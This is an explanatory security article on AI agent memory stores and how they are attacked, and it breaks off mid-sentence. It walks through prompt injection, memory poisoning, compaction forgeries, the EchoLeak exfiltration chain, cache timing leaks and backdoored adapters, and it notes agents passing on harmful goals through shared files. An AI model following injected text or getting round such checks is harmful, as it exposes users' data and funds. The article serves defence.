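# Securing the memory of AI agents: context windows, retrieval stores, long-term memory and LoRA adapters

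## The four places where an agent keeps information

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and can call tools such as search, email or code execution. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, also requires that the system keep state from one turn to the next and change something outside itself. Both conditions matter for security. A plain chatbot's error gives someone a bad answer to read, but an agent may also act on that answer, and it may still hold whatever caused the error when the next person uses it.

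An agent keeps information in four places. The context window is the text given to the model at one step. A retrieval store is a searchable collection of documents. Long-term memory is the set of records the agent keeps from one session to the next. A LoRA adapter is a small set of trained weights that changes how the model behaves. Different people write to each of these, and a control that protects one can be useless for another. For example, a filter that scans text cannot check an adapter's weights.

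A hypothetical support agent at a software company illustrates the differences. The agent reads customers' tickets and looks up web pages about the errors they mention. It searches 100,000 passages of the company's documents and keeps notes on each customer. It runs on an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has released for download) with one LoRA adapter for support work. It can send email and issue refunds, which gives attackers a reason to target it.

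### The context window

The context window is the text the model reads at one step: instructions, the conversation (including the model's own earlier replies), tool results and anything recalled from storage. The software around the model assembles this text anew for each step, and several people may have written parts of it. For the support agent, the company wrote the instructions, a customer wrote the ticket, and a stranger may have written the web page.

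The context window lasts no longer than the session. When it fills up or the session ends, many agents perform compaction, in which the model replaces the long conversation with a summary. Some agents save that summary to long-term memory, so text from the window can remain after the window is gone. The window is ordinary text, so a person can read all of it, but only if somebody logged it.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent still needs the other stores, however large its context window is. A larger window improves recall within a session, but its contents do not carry over to the next session automatically.

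### The retrieval store

A retrieval store is a collection of document passages with an index of embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. A separate model, usually much smaller than the agent's own, computes the embeddings. The company cuts its manuals and release notes into passages, runs each passage through this model, and saves the embedding with the text. When a ticket comes in, the agent embeds the question with the same model and looks for the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

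A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity. For a question $q$ and a passage $p$,

$$\text{sim}(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}.$$

The score is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Top-k search ranks the passages by this score and adds the $k$ best to the context window.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Say a question about refunds has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). A passage on refund policy at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96, a passage on invoices at (1, 0) scores 0.8, and a passage on printer drivers at (−0.6, 0.8) scores 0. With $k=2$ the model gets the first two and never sees the third. At $k=5$ the support agent's model sees 5 passages out of 100,000 for a given question. (Stores of that size often use an approximate index, which finds most of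 the nearest passages without scoring every one. Some systems combine embeddings with keyword matching.)

The score measures only how closely a passage resembles the question, not who wrote it or whether it is true. The search also returns $k$ passages even if they match poorly, unless the designer has set a minimum score.

Company staff and the automatic imports they have set up write to this store, and a passage stays until someone deletes or replaces it. Any single passage is easy to read, but reading all 100,000 is much harder, and people can't interpret the embeddings by looking at them.

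### Long-term memory

Long-term memory consists of records that the agent writes about users, events and past tasks, and reads in later sessions. The support agent might note that a customer runs the Linux version and prefers email to the phone. It might also note that the customer got a refund in March for a double charge. Records of particular events are called episodic.

Long-term memory can be built just like a retrieval store. In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe that both use vector indexes and semantic search, and that the boundary between them has blurred. As a working distinction, they say that classical retrieval draws on knowledge somebody maintains outside the agent, while agent memory grows out of the agent's own interactions. For security, this is the difference that matters, because an employee can review a manual before it enters the retrieval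 store, but customer notes enter memory all day, typically without review.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, define a memory system as a triple:

$$\mathcal{M}=(S,W,R),\qquad W:\mathcal{C}\to S,\qquad R:\mathcal{Q}\to\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{E}).$$

$S$ is the persistent store. The write function $W$ turns the context $\mathcal{C}$ into an update to the store. The retrieval function $R$ takes a query from $\mathcal{Q}$ and returns a subset of the stored entries $\mathcal{E}$. For the support agent, $S$ is the database of customer notes, $W$ is the step in which the model reads a conversation and selects what to record, and $R$ is the lookup when that customer comes back.

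The input to $W$ is the whole context, including the stranger's web page. In many agents the model decides what to save, with little guidance. Dash and colleagues found system prompts that contained little more than an instruction to save relevant or important information.

The contents of $S$ may not match anything a person wrote, either. Hu and colleagues split writing to memory into formation, which extracts candidate records from what happened, and evolution, which merges them with older records, settles conflicts and discards some. A note that an auditor finds in the database may therefore have been rewritten several times since the original remark.

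Dash and colleagues separate factual memory and records of past experience from procedural memory, which holds sequences of steps that the agent loads and follows when a matching task comes up. They rate procedural memory the higher-impact target because it directly controls what the agent does.

Records last until they expire or something deletes them, so a carelessly built system keeps them indefinitely. They are usually text, so a person can read and correct them, but an intruder can also read and alter them.

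### The LoRA adapter

The fourth store holds no text at all. A language model computes its output with large matrices of numbers, its weights, and adjusting all of them for one company's purposes is expensive. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the original weights frozen and training two thin matrices alongside them. For one weight matrix $W$ (not the write function above), the adapted matrix is

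$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $n$ columns, then $B$ is $d\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times n$, where the rank $r$ is a small number that the trainer picks. An input $x$ that used to give $Wx$ now gives $Wx+BAx$, usually with a constant scaling factor on the second term. Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so at first the adapter changes nothing.

GPT-3, the largest model in the original LoRA experiments, has square attention matrices with $d=n=12{,}288$, so each holds 150,994,944 numbers. A rank-16 adapter for one of these matrices holds $16\times(12{,}288+12{,}288)=393{,}216$, or about 0.26% as many. Hu and colleagues adapted only two kinds of matrix, at rank 4, which shrank the file they had to save for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB. People easily share files of that size.

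An adapter takes up no room in the context window because it acts directly on the model's computation. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) gives this as the general advantage of non-textual memory, since the model does not have to re-read its history as prompt tokens. Once the company loads the adapter for all its traffic, the adapter affects every step of every customer session.

The company can keep the adapter as a separate file or merge it into the model by computing $W+BA$ once and saving the result. *BaLoRA* (2026) describes merging as removing any extra overhead at inference. After a merge, anyone who wants to restore the original weights needs either the exact $B$ and $A$, to subtract $BA$, or a clean copy of the base model.

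A training run writes the adapter from examples that a company employee or an unknown person on a model-sharing site may have chosen. The adapter stays in force until an operator replaces it. Anyone can open the file, but it holds hundreds of thousands of decimals per matrix, and no single one means "approve refunds". Chu points out that a harmful payload in the weights leaves auditors no trail in the memory logs.

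Some systems also save the numerical values a model computes as it reads text, so that they don't have to be computed again. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which reusing such a cache could lead to different decisions than recomputing it from the same visible text. In such a system, a complete log of the text therefore doesn't capture everything the model had to work with.

### One sequence of tokens

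Everything except the adapter reaches the model through the context window as a single sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. Special markers label which parts came from the user and which came from a tool. But the model has only learned in training to take these markers into account, and no mechanism stops it from following an instruction in text labelled as a web page.

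This allows indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or email, and the model follows them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept. The attacker doesn't need an account or any direct contact with the agent. They only need to put text where the agent will probably pick it up, such as on a page about an error code that the company's customers often report.

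Security engineers have already dealt with confusion between data and commands in databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form that expects a name. The fix is the parameterised query, which guarantees that the database engine never treats the typed value as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token. He advises designers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable" deputy and to limit what it can do when someone confuses it.

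A model can confuse data with instructions even when there is no attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) set up a simulated email client on Phi-3-medium and told the model to summarise emails without acting on requests inside them. When a harmless email about a team event asked its recipient to send back a confirmation, the model sent one.

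They also built a test for the problem, with 9,160 items. Each item hides a small unrelated request, the probe, either among the instructions or in the data. In one, the task is to judge the sentiment of a business report and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" turns up in the output, the model has answered the probe. The separation score is

$$\widehat{\text{sep}}=\frac{\text{items answered when the probe is an instruction but not when it is data}}{\text{items answered when the probe is an instruction}}.$$

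A model with perfect separation scores 1. All the models in the study fell well short of high separation, and rewording the prompt or fine-tuning either didn't help much or made the model less useful. Those models are now old, but *ASIDE* (2025), which tries to build the separation into the model's architecture, uses the same test items.

More recent evidence comes from models' internal activations. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers to tell from these activations which role a model assigns to a piece of text. They trained the classifiers on identical web text wrapped in different role markers, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. They then relabelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. Across four open models, the classifiers still put the probability of "user" at 76–88% on average,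 and "tool" never got above 20%. The style of the text had more effect than its label, and the strength of this confusion predicted which injections worked. The four models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the largest commercial ones, but it suggests that labelling a web page as untrusted is a weak defence on its own.

### Poisoning, tampering and leakage

Poisoning is one of three things that can go wrong with a store. It means getting harmful content into the store through a route that content normally takes. For example, a customer claims in a ticket that he has a standing exemption from refund checks, and the support agent saves this as a fact about him.

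Tampering means altering stored content directly, through access to the file, database or weights. Here a contractor with the database password types the same false exemption into the customer's record. The two records may be identical, but tighter database permissions would stop only the contractor, because the customer never touched the database. Dash and colleagues make the same distinction in their study of memory poisoning, which excludes attackers who can modify memory directly.

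Leakage is the disclosure of stored content, or of facts about it, to someone not entitled to it. For example, the support agent leaks if it quotes its notes on one customer when answering another. Even confirming that a rival firm has an open ticket is leakage.

An indirect prompt injection poisons the context window. If the agent doesn't store the injected text, the harm ends with the session, apart from any actions the agent has already taken, such as paying a refund. If the agent saves the text to its notes, the injection also poisons long-term memory, and the next session starts with that text in its context window.

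For the support agent, the four stores compare like this:

| Store | Lifetime | Who or what writes it | What reads it, and how | Ease of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | One step to one session | The company, the customer, authors of web pages, the model itself | The model, in full, at each step | Easy if someone logs it; long |
| Retrieval store | Until someone deletes or replaces the passage | Company staff and automatic imports | Top-k search, which passes a few passages to the model | Easy for one passage, impractical for 100,000; embeddings are unreadable |
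| Long-term memory | Until deletion or expiry, often indefinite | The agent, from whatever was in its context | The retrieval function, in later sessions | Easy to read and edit; hard to trace to an origin after rewriting |
| LoRA adapter | Until an operator replaces it | A training run, on data chosen by the company or a third party | The model's computation, at every step, outside the context window | The file opens, but the numbers do not reveal the behaviour |

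## Listing who can write to and read from each store

Anyone securing an agent first needs a diagram that shows every path into and out of its stores and names whoever controls each end. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from a software security non-profit, organises this work around four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did that well enough. The diagram answers the first question, and the second is hard to answer without it.

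The drawing for the support agent has a box for each of the four stores. Arrows run into each box from the people and systems that supply its content, and out to whatever receives it. The outgoing arrows are easier to forget. Besides replying to customers, the agent puts text into web searches, emails and refund requests, and the company's logs and backups keep copies. OWASP's list of an agent's components includes long-term memory and the database behind a retrieval store but has no separate entry for adapters, so the team has to add one.

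Ordinary files belong in the drawing too. Lin and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Das and colleagues gave agents harmful goals through their system prompts. The agents could save those goals for later agents to pursue. When the researchers switched off the memory interface, some agents passed the goals on through shared files instead.

### Attackers in order of access

The attacker with the least access is the author of a web page or email that the agent reads. Dash and colleagues study only this attacker, who has public documentation and a place to put text but no other access. The attacker can't see or edit the memory, can't pose as the user and doesn't know which model the agent runs on.

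An ordinary user can also talk to the agent, read its answers and try again, which can be enough to poison its memory. In MINJA (Dong and colleagues, 2025), an attack included in the survey by Lin and colleagues, the attacker only sends queries, and the agent writes the malicious record itself.

Another customer with the same kind of account may try to get into someone else's data or session. Whether they succeed depends mostly on how the company built the store. If the support agent keeps all customers' notes in one pool, a search for one customer can return a note about another.

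The agent searches the document collection for every customer. Someone who writes to the collection may be an employee, or a stranger whose public page is imported automatically.

An adapter's publisher may not know the company exists, but a single download is enough to put the publisher's weights into every step of every session.

An insider with storage access can tamper with any store, and so can an outsider who has stolen the insider's password.

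This order ranks attackers by access, which doesn't always match the harm they can do. The adapter's publisher, for example, can do more harm than most insiders. The order is useful for reading security claims, because a defence that works against one attacker may do nothing about another. Dash and colleagues leave out malicious users and memory shared between users, as well as tampering, so a good result in their tests wouldn't show that the support agent's customers are safe from each other.

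### Four channels into long-term memory

Long-term memory needs the closest scrutiny because the agent itself writes most of it. Dash and colleagues identify four channels for writing to it, which differ in what starts a write and what determines its content.

The first channel is an explicit instruction. For example, a web page contains an instruction to record that a customer is exempt from refund checks, and the agent records it. Dash and colleagues call this a direct write because the instruction both starts the write and supplies the content. In the other three channels, the model works out what to store, which they call an inferred write.

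The second channel is a standing policy in the system prompt, such as an instruction to save useful information. Under this policy, the agent may save a page's claim that a certain error always entitles the customer to a refund, even if the page contains no instruction to save it.

Compaction is the third, in agents that save the summary to memory. The compaction prompt and the model's own summarising decide what survives.

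The fourth channel turns a finished task into a reusable procedure. Suppose the support agent solves an unfamiliar billing problem in six steps, one of which came from a stranger's page. It may save all six as its method for such problems. An agent can save a procedure this way after encountering a new kind of workflow, recovering from an error, being corrected by the user or simply succeeding.

The same web page can get into memory through any of these channels. More formally, channel $i$ has a trigger condition $\tau_i$ and a decision function

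$$\phi_i:\mathcal{C}\to\{0,1\},$$

which takes the context and returns 1 if the write should go ahead. A designer can therefore make the trigger fire less often or make the decision stricter. A filter that looks for commands to remember something helps mainly with the first channel, because content for the others needn't contain a command.

### Nine vulnerabilities in three layers

Dash and colleagues then list nine vulnerabilities that let an attacker use these channels. Two are in the model. It confuses data with instructions, which opens the first channel. It also can't reliably tell which source a statement came from once several sources share the context window, so it may give a stranger's claim about refunds as much weight as the company's own. Dash and colleagues link this second vulnerability to the standing-policy channel and, in their summary table, to compaction. The support company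 can't fix either vulnerability, so it has to design around them.

The next two weaknesses are in the prompts. Write policies contain vague instructions, such as to save useful information, and compaction prompts typically lack an instruction to keep trusted and untrusted sources apart. Both are easy to improve by rewriting a few sentences, but the improvement still relies on the model following those sentences while it reads an attacker's text.

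The remaining five are in the architecture:

- Nothing checks a record between the model's decision to save it and the save itself.
- All sources share one context window, so text from any of them can influence what the agent writes.
- Outsiders can influence when compaction happens, because long inputs fill the window. An attacker can pad a document so that compaction starts while the malicious text is still there. In Hermes, an open-source agent that Dash and colleagues tested, the threshold is 2,200 characters, or less than 400 words.
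- Nothing inspects a new procedure before the agent saves it.
- Some agents revise their own procedures. Each run that ends without an error counts as evidence that the steps are good, including the attacker's step, and later revisions build on it. Dash and colleagues find this only in Hermes.

Adding the missing checks is probably the best first step for the support company. One checkpoint in front of the notes database would cover the first three channels, and a second in front of saved procedures would cover the fourth. Deciding what the checkpoints should look for is the hard part, because a false refund policy can read exactly like a true one.

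Agents also differ in how they read from memory. Hermes copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so a poisoned record is always in the context. OpenClaw, the other open-source agent in the tests, reads its memory only when it calls a search tool. Dash and colleagues found Hermes much easier to poison overall, which they attribute to it writing to memory more freely as well as reading from it automatically.

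### The six phases of a stored record

In the November 2026 revision of their survey, Lin and colleagues follow a record through six phases: write, store, retrieve, execute, share and propagate, and forget and rollback. The customer's false claim to be exempt from refund checks can serve as an example of such a record.

In the write phase, the agent saves the claim. In the store phase, the system indexes the record, compresses it, merges it with others and may eventually discard it. If the agent merges several such notes into a general lesson about loyal customers, the lesson may rank higher in later searches and look more authoritative than the original claim.

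In the retrieve phase, the customer returns and a search puts the note into the context window. In the execute phase, the model plans and calls tools with the note in its context, and pays the refund. Lin and colleagues cite work by Xu and colleagues (2026) in which a prominent enough memory overrode the user's explicit instruction and determined which tools the agent called.

In the share and propagate phase, a billing agent that reads the same notes may pick up the claim, or someone may promote it from one customer's notes to the whole company's. In the forget and rollback phase, staff delete the note or restore an earlier version of the memory, but a summary made in the meantime may still contain the claim.

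The ticket and the refund can be weeks apart, in different sessions. Neither looks like an attack to a filter that examines one session at a time, because the first session contains only a customer making a claim and the second only an agent following its notes.

### How content moves from one store to another

OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a case of content moving between stores. Researchers at Cisco, the author's employer, found the vulnerability in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and named it MemoryTrap. A developer copies a code repository and asks the agent for help. The agent suggests installing some missing packages, and the developer agrees. Malicious content from the project then reaches the agent's persistent memory, its system prompt and its global hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points in the agent's work). From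 there it can influence sessions in other projects, even after a reboot. After Cisco reported it, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, which closed this route into the agent's most trusted text.

The support agent could carry content even further. It reads a stranger's page, which says that a certain error entitles customers to a refund, and the claim enters the context window. Compaction puts the claim into a summary, which the agent saves to its notes. Some months later, the company trains a new adapter on sessions that customers rated highly, and customers who got refunds tend to give high ratings. The claim has now influenced the weights, and deleting the note won't undo that. The last two steps depend on the company's choices, though, and the claim can't reach the weights this way if the company never trains on sessions.

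An agent's notes can also state a claim more confidently than the user did. Lin and colleagues report that this sometimes happened in tests by Mao and colleagues (2026), in which a user made a claim in one session and the researchers tested the agent in a new one.

The usual mistake is to label content by where it is stored instead of where it came from. For example, everything in a company's notes database may be treated as internal, even text that a stranger wrote on a web page. *Trust No History*, a conference talk by Kaharova and Komenda, illustrates this mistake with an invented bank. The first agent reads a poisoned wiki page and records that a vendor qualifies for fast approval. The second agent cites the first agent's policy review as its source. The third cites the agreement of the other two and approves the payment. The file now seems to show support from three agents, but all of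 that support depends on the wiki page, which none of the later records mention.

A better rule is that a derived record keeps the labels of all its sources and gets no more trust than the least trusted of them. The support agent's summary would still carry a label for the stranger's page, and the refund tool could refuse to act on it. Lin and colleagues include this kind of traceability among the five governance requirements they propose for memory. However, a summary of a whole session usually mixes trusted and untrusted text, so all of it gets the lower label. Summarising the two separately reduces this problem but takes more work per session.

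### The support agent's paths

For the support agent, the main paths look like this. The last column gives only the control to build first.

| Path | Who controls the content or the request | Worst consequence | First control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page to context window | Any stranger | The agent pays a refund or sends an email for the attacker | A limit on refunds and emails, enforced outside the model |
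| Ticket to customer notes | The customer | A false exemption applies at every later visit | A check of any claimed entitlement against the billing system |
| Compaction summary to customer notes | Everyone with text in the window, strangers included | A stranger's claim becomes a company fact | Source labels that survive summarising |
| Finished task to saved procedure | Everyone whose text influenced the steps | The agent repeats a harmful step on every similar ticket | Human approval before first use |
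| Document import to retrieval store | Staff, and strangers whose pages the import copies | A false policy reaches every customer who asks about it | A short list of approved sources |
| Customer notes to another customer's session | The customer who asks | Disclosure of private notes | A separate store for each customer |
| Retrieval store to reply | Any customer | Disclosure of internal documents | A permission check on each passage before the model sees it |
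| Saved sessions to training data to adapter | Customers, strangers, and the staff who pick the examples | Bad behaviour in every session, with no visible origin | A source record for each training example |
| Downloaded adapter to model | The publisher | A backdoor in every session | A ban on adapters that nobody has tested |
| Direct access to any store | An insider, or an intruder with a stolen password | Unnoticed changes to notes, documents or weights | Narrow permissions, and logs that insiders can't edit |

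Strangers appear in half of these rows, although they have the least access. If the company labelled content by location, it would notice them only in the first row.

### OWASP's category for memory poisoning

Security teams often have to report such risks under a standard heading. One is ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning, the sixth entry in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) released on 9 December 2025 after work with more than 100 experts. The post that launched the list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), gives an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini as the example. The Cisco researcher who described MemoryTrap and co-leads the entry says the category is distinct because the system goes on trusting the attacker's content after the first encounter. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the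 entry as covering poisoned retrieval data and embeddings as well as memory.

An injection that redirects the agent within one session fits better under ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack. A malicious adapter fits best under ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities. Because leakage between customers isn't poisoning, a team that works only through ASI06 could miss it. For risks in retrieval stores, OWASP's threat guide refers readers to a separate list for language-model applications. The relevant entry in that list's 2025 edition is LLM08, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, but OWASP has since published a 2026 edition, so a team should check the number before citing it.

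## Protecting the context window during a session

Strangers can reach the context window more easily than any other store, because the support agent reads their web pages while it works. Any text they inject may be gone when the session ends, but one session is long enough for the agent to pay a refund or send out a customer's data.

### From a tool result to a tool call

Suppose a stranger publishes a page about a common error code and hides in it an instruction to send a refund to the stranger's account. A customer reports the error, and the model outputs a request to fetch the page. The harness, the software that runs the model and its tools, fetches the page and adds its text to the context window as a tool result. The model reads the whole sequence and continues it. If it follows the instruction, it outputs a call to the refund tool with the stranger's account as an argument. The harness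 passes the call to the payment system, which pays because the request carries the agent's valid credentials. The confirmation comes back as another tool result, and the agent continues with the ticket.

The company can intervene before the text enters the context window or before a tool call reaches the tool, or it can restrict what the tool can do. Only the last two measures still help once the model has followed an instruction in the text.

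An injection success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts and the safeguards in place. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

An attack that succeeds 1% of the time therefore has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, and a 63% chance in 100. Real attackers may do better because they can learn from their failures.

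Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, banking, travel and Slack tasks and plants instructions in the data. An undefended agent running on gpt-4o-mini, a small, old model, completed the attacker's action in 33 of 100 pairings of a task with an injection. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, ran a live test of a coding agent on the newer gpt-5.6-luna. The agent read a poisoned set-up guide in six sessions and at first refused to run the attacker's script in all of them, but in three it ran the script later, after compaction.

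### How compaction turns a stranger's text into the user's

Dabirsiaghi, of the security company Pixee, examined how nine open-source coding agents summarise a long conversation. Five of them first flatten the conversation into a single string, with a text label before each message to show who wrote it. They don't escape text in web pages that matches these labels, so a page can contain a line that looks like a message from the user, such as a standing approval to run a script. The model summarises the string accurately and lists the approval among the user's instructions. The harness then discards the original page, and the agent continues from its own summary, which it has no obvious reason to doubt.

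The forged approval became a user instruction in 87–100% of runs on the five flattening harnesses. The other four keep each message's role in a separate field that a page can't write to, and the attack failed in all 60 runs on them, though if the runs were independent, that is still compatible with a true success rate of about 5%. In a separate test on pi, one of the flattening harnesses, the rate was 87% with the forged label and 6% when the same words had no label. Escaping the labels is therefore a simple fix for most of this problem.

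The live test also used pi. After compaction the user asked what came next, and the agent ran the script in three of the six poisoned sessions. It never did so in five comparison sessions that used the same guide without the forged line. If the forged line had no effect, all three runs would still fall in the poisoned group about one time in eight. Dabirsiaghi's staged tests add some support. An agent that received the poisoned summary ran the command in 5 of 5 runs when the conversation was about 26,000 tokens long, and in 2 of 5 at 263,000. The counts were the same when the user had genuinely approved the command. In long sessions the agent was evidently more careful about the command itself, but it didn't detect the forgery.

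The best protection in these tests was the agent's own earlier written inspection of the script, together with its reasons for refusing. When the conversation contained both, the agent ran the script in only 1 of 50 runs. Summaries usually kept the inspection in those tests, but compaction had dropped it in the live sessions that failed.

Keeping roles in separate fields solves only part of the problem, because it also matters where the harness puts the finished summary. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and every one put the summary back into the conversation as a user message. Codex did this even though it is one of the four harnesses that resisted the forged label.

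Placing the summary in a user message undermines safeguards that rely on the user's request. Progent, for example, has a model read the latest user message and list the permitted tool calls, then blocks all others. After compaction, the latest user message is the summary. In one experiment, the user gave the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which listed a different account number but contained no instructions. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions based on the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when gpt-4o wrote them and 59% when gpt-5.5 did. Permissions based on the user's own words never allowed such a payment.

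Recent models are good at spotting injected instructions. When they wrote the summaries, they marked the instruction as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account number. They rarely marked an account number that appeared as ordinary data, and Fei and colleagues prove that no amount of care with the text can fully fix this. Let $p_L$ be the probability that a safeguard accepts a value from a legitimate record, and $p_A$ the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. If the safeguard can read the text but can't tell who wrote which part, then

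$$p_L-p_A\le \text{TV}(P_L,P_A).$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between legitimate and forged texts, which is 0 if they look the same and 1 if they never overlap. If the distance is 0.1, a safeguard that accepts 95% of real notices must accept at least 85% of forged ones. A better summarising prompt can't get around this limit, so the system needs information about where the record came from.

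The following results are all from 2026. Each run gave the attacker one prepared injection, with no chance to adapt it.

| Test | Safeguard outside the model | Attacker's action completed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, gpt-4o-mini (Fei and colleagues) | None | 33 of 100 |
| Same injections after compaction | Progent, reading the summary | 31 of 100; 26 in a repeat |
| Rent payment after compaction, gpt-5.4-mini | Progent, reading the summary | 33 of 80 |
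| Same payment | Progent, reading only the user's own messages | 0 of 80 |
| pi after compaction, gpt-5.6-luna (Dabirsiaghi) | None | 3 of 6 |

### EchoLeak

An injection can also make an agent disclose what is in its context window. The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their email, files and chats. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how his team at Aim Labs got data out by sending one email from outside the organisation:

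1. The email had to pass Microsoft's injection classifier. The researchers worded the instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let the email through.
2. Copilot had to retrieve the email. The researchers made it long and repeated the instructions under headings on common topics such as onboarding and leave. The idea was that retrieval would cut it into passages, so that different questions would each match one of them.
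3. An employee asked Copilot about one of these topics. The email entered the context window alongside internal documents and the employee's earlier messages.
4. The instructions told the model to take the most sensitive information in its context and put it into a web address on the attacker's server.
5. Copilot normally removed external links from its answers, but the filter missed an alternative way of writing links in Markdown, the formatting language of its replies. The same notation worked for images, which a browser loads without a click.
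6. The browser only loaded images from a list of approved domains. One of them belonged to Microsoft Teams and ran a service that fetches other web addresses on request. It fetched the attacker's address, with the secret in it.

The email also included an instruction to its "recipient" never to refer to it, which kept it out of Copilot's cited sources. "Zero-click" means the employee didn't have to click on anything, but they did have to ask a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email.

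Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised the patch that May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft registered the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10 (TechRepublic, *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*). Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected.

Willison (2025) sees EchoLeak as another case of what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. The support agent has all three. It can hardly do its job without customer notes or web pages, so its ways of sending data out are the easiest part to restrict. If the chat page displayed no external images or links, steps 5 and 6 would fail there. The company would have to restrict web searches and emails separately. The list of approved domains didn't stop EchoLeak because a domain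 is only as safe as the least safe service running on it.

### Timing leaks from shared prompt caches

A prompt cache can reveal a customer's text even if the model never outputs it. The provider can save the values a model computes as it reads a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text, so the reply starts sooner. If several customers share the cache, one of them can infer from a fast reply that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

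An attacker can use reply speed to test guesses about a prompt. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) describes an attack in which a language model proposes continuations and the attacker keeps those that get fast replies. By repeating this, the attacker can rebuild a prompt piece by piece or fill in a missing name. The serving software vLLM caches text in blocks of 16 tokens, so the attacker has to guess a whole block at a time. Short gaps in a known template are therefore much easier to recover than free text.

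Gu and colleagues audited commercial APIs for shared caches in 2025. According to *KeyPooling* (2026), they used statistical timing tests to find out whether a provider cached prompts and how widely it shared the cache. The tests compare reply times for prompts that should be in the cache and for new ones. If one account gets faster replies to prompts that another account has already sent, by more than chance would explain, the two accounts share a cache. The audit detected sharing among all users at seven providers, including OpenAI. The timings also gave evidence about the undisclosed architecture of OpenAI's embedding model.

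Sun and Xiao (2026) report in *Where the Savings Go* that commercial APIs now restrict each cache to one organisation, workspace or account. This doesn't protect people who share an account, and Sun and Xiao have observed relay services that send many clients' requests through the same credentials. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, raises the same concern about the gateway OpenRouter. An attacker may not need to time responses, because some providers report how many input tokens came from the cache. *KeyPooling* uses this count as its main measurement.

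Sun and Xiao show that a shared cache still leaks information when the server delays fast replies as a defence. When the server skips work for one request, every request waiting behind it finishes earlier, so an attacker can send a guess together with some small requests and time only the small ones. In one test, a cached text of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68–69 milliseconds early.

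Sun and Xiao then replayed real traffic on one vLLM server at up to half its capacity and guessed whether texts of at least 256 tokens were cached. A single guess had an advantage of at least 0.98, where advantage is the rate of "cached" answers when the text was cached minus the rate when it wasn't. Reducing the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server required random delays averaging 9 to 16 times the time that caching saved. *CacheSolidarity* proposes sharing only part of the cache, but Sun and Xiao could read its ownership flags with an advantage of 0.97–0.98.

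The support agent's customers all reach the model through the company's single account, so the provider's separation of accounts doesn't protect them from each other. The company can add a salt, a value unique to each customer, to the cache key of every request. Under Sun and Xiao's assumptions, giving each account its own salt prevents leaks through the cache, and giving each customer one should do the same if the company assigns them correctly. The agent completes the same tasks, but more slowly and at higher cost. In vLLM, each block's key depends on the block before it, so a salt at the start changes every later key. The server then has to process even the company's standard instructions again for each customer.

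### Altered history and saved state

Many model APIs keep no record of a conversation, so the client sends the whole history with every request. If the support company's chat page keeps that history in the browser, a customer can tamper with it. They could add a reply in which the agent approves a refund, and the model would treat this as its own earlier decision.

Fei and colleagues tested a similar change in Codex, whose reviewer, Guardian, checks actions with side effects against what the user has authorised. They rewrote the summary in a saved session file so that it listed a payment to the attacker as a pending request from the user. An earlier version of Guardian approved 5 of 33 such payments. On 15 October 2026, OpenAI changed Guardian to treat summaries as text written by the assistant, and the later version approved none.

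Correct labels don't stop someone from copying an old approval to a new place or deleting a later cancellation. Fei and colleagues therefore designed a gate that also checks order and completeness. It gives each user message a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only the holder of a secret key can compute. For message $i$ with text $x$ and origin $o$ in session $s$, the tag is

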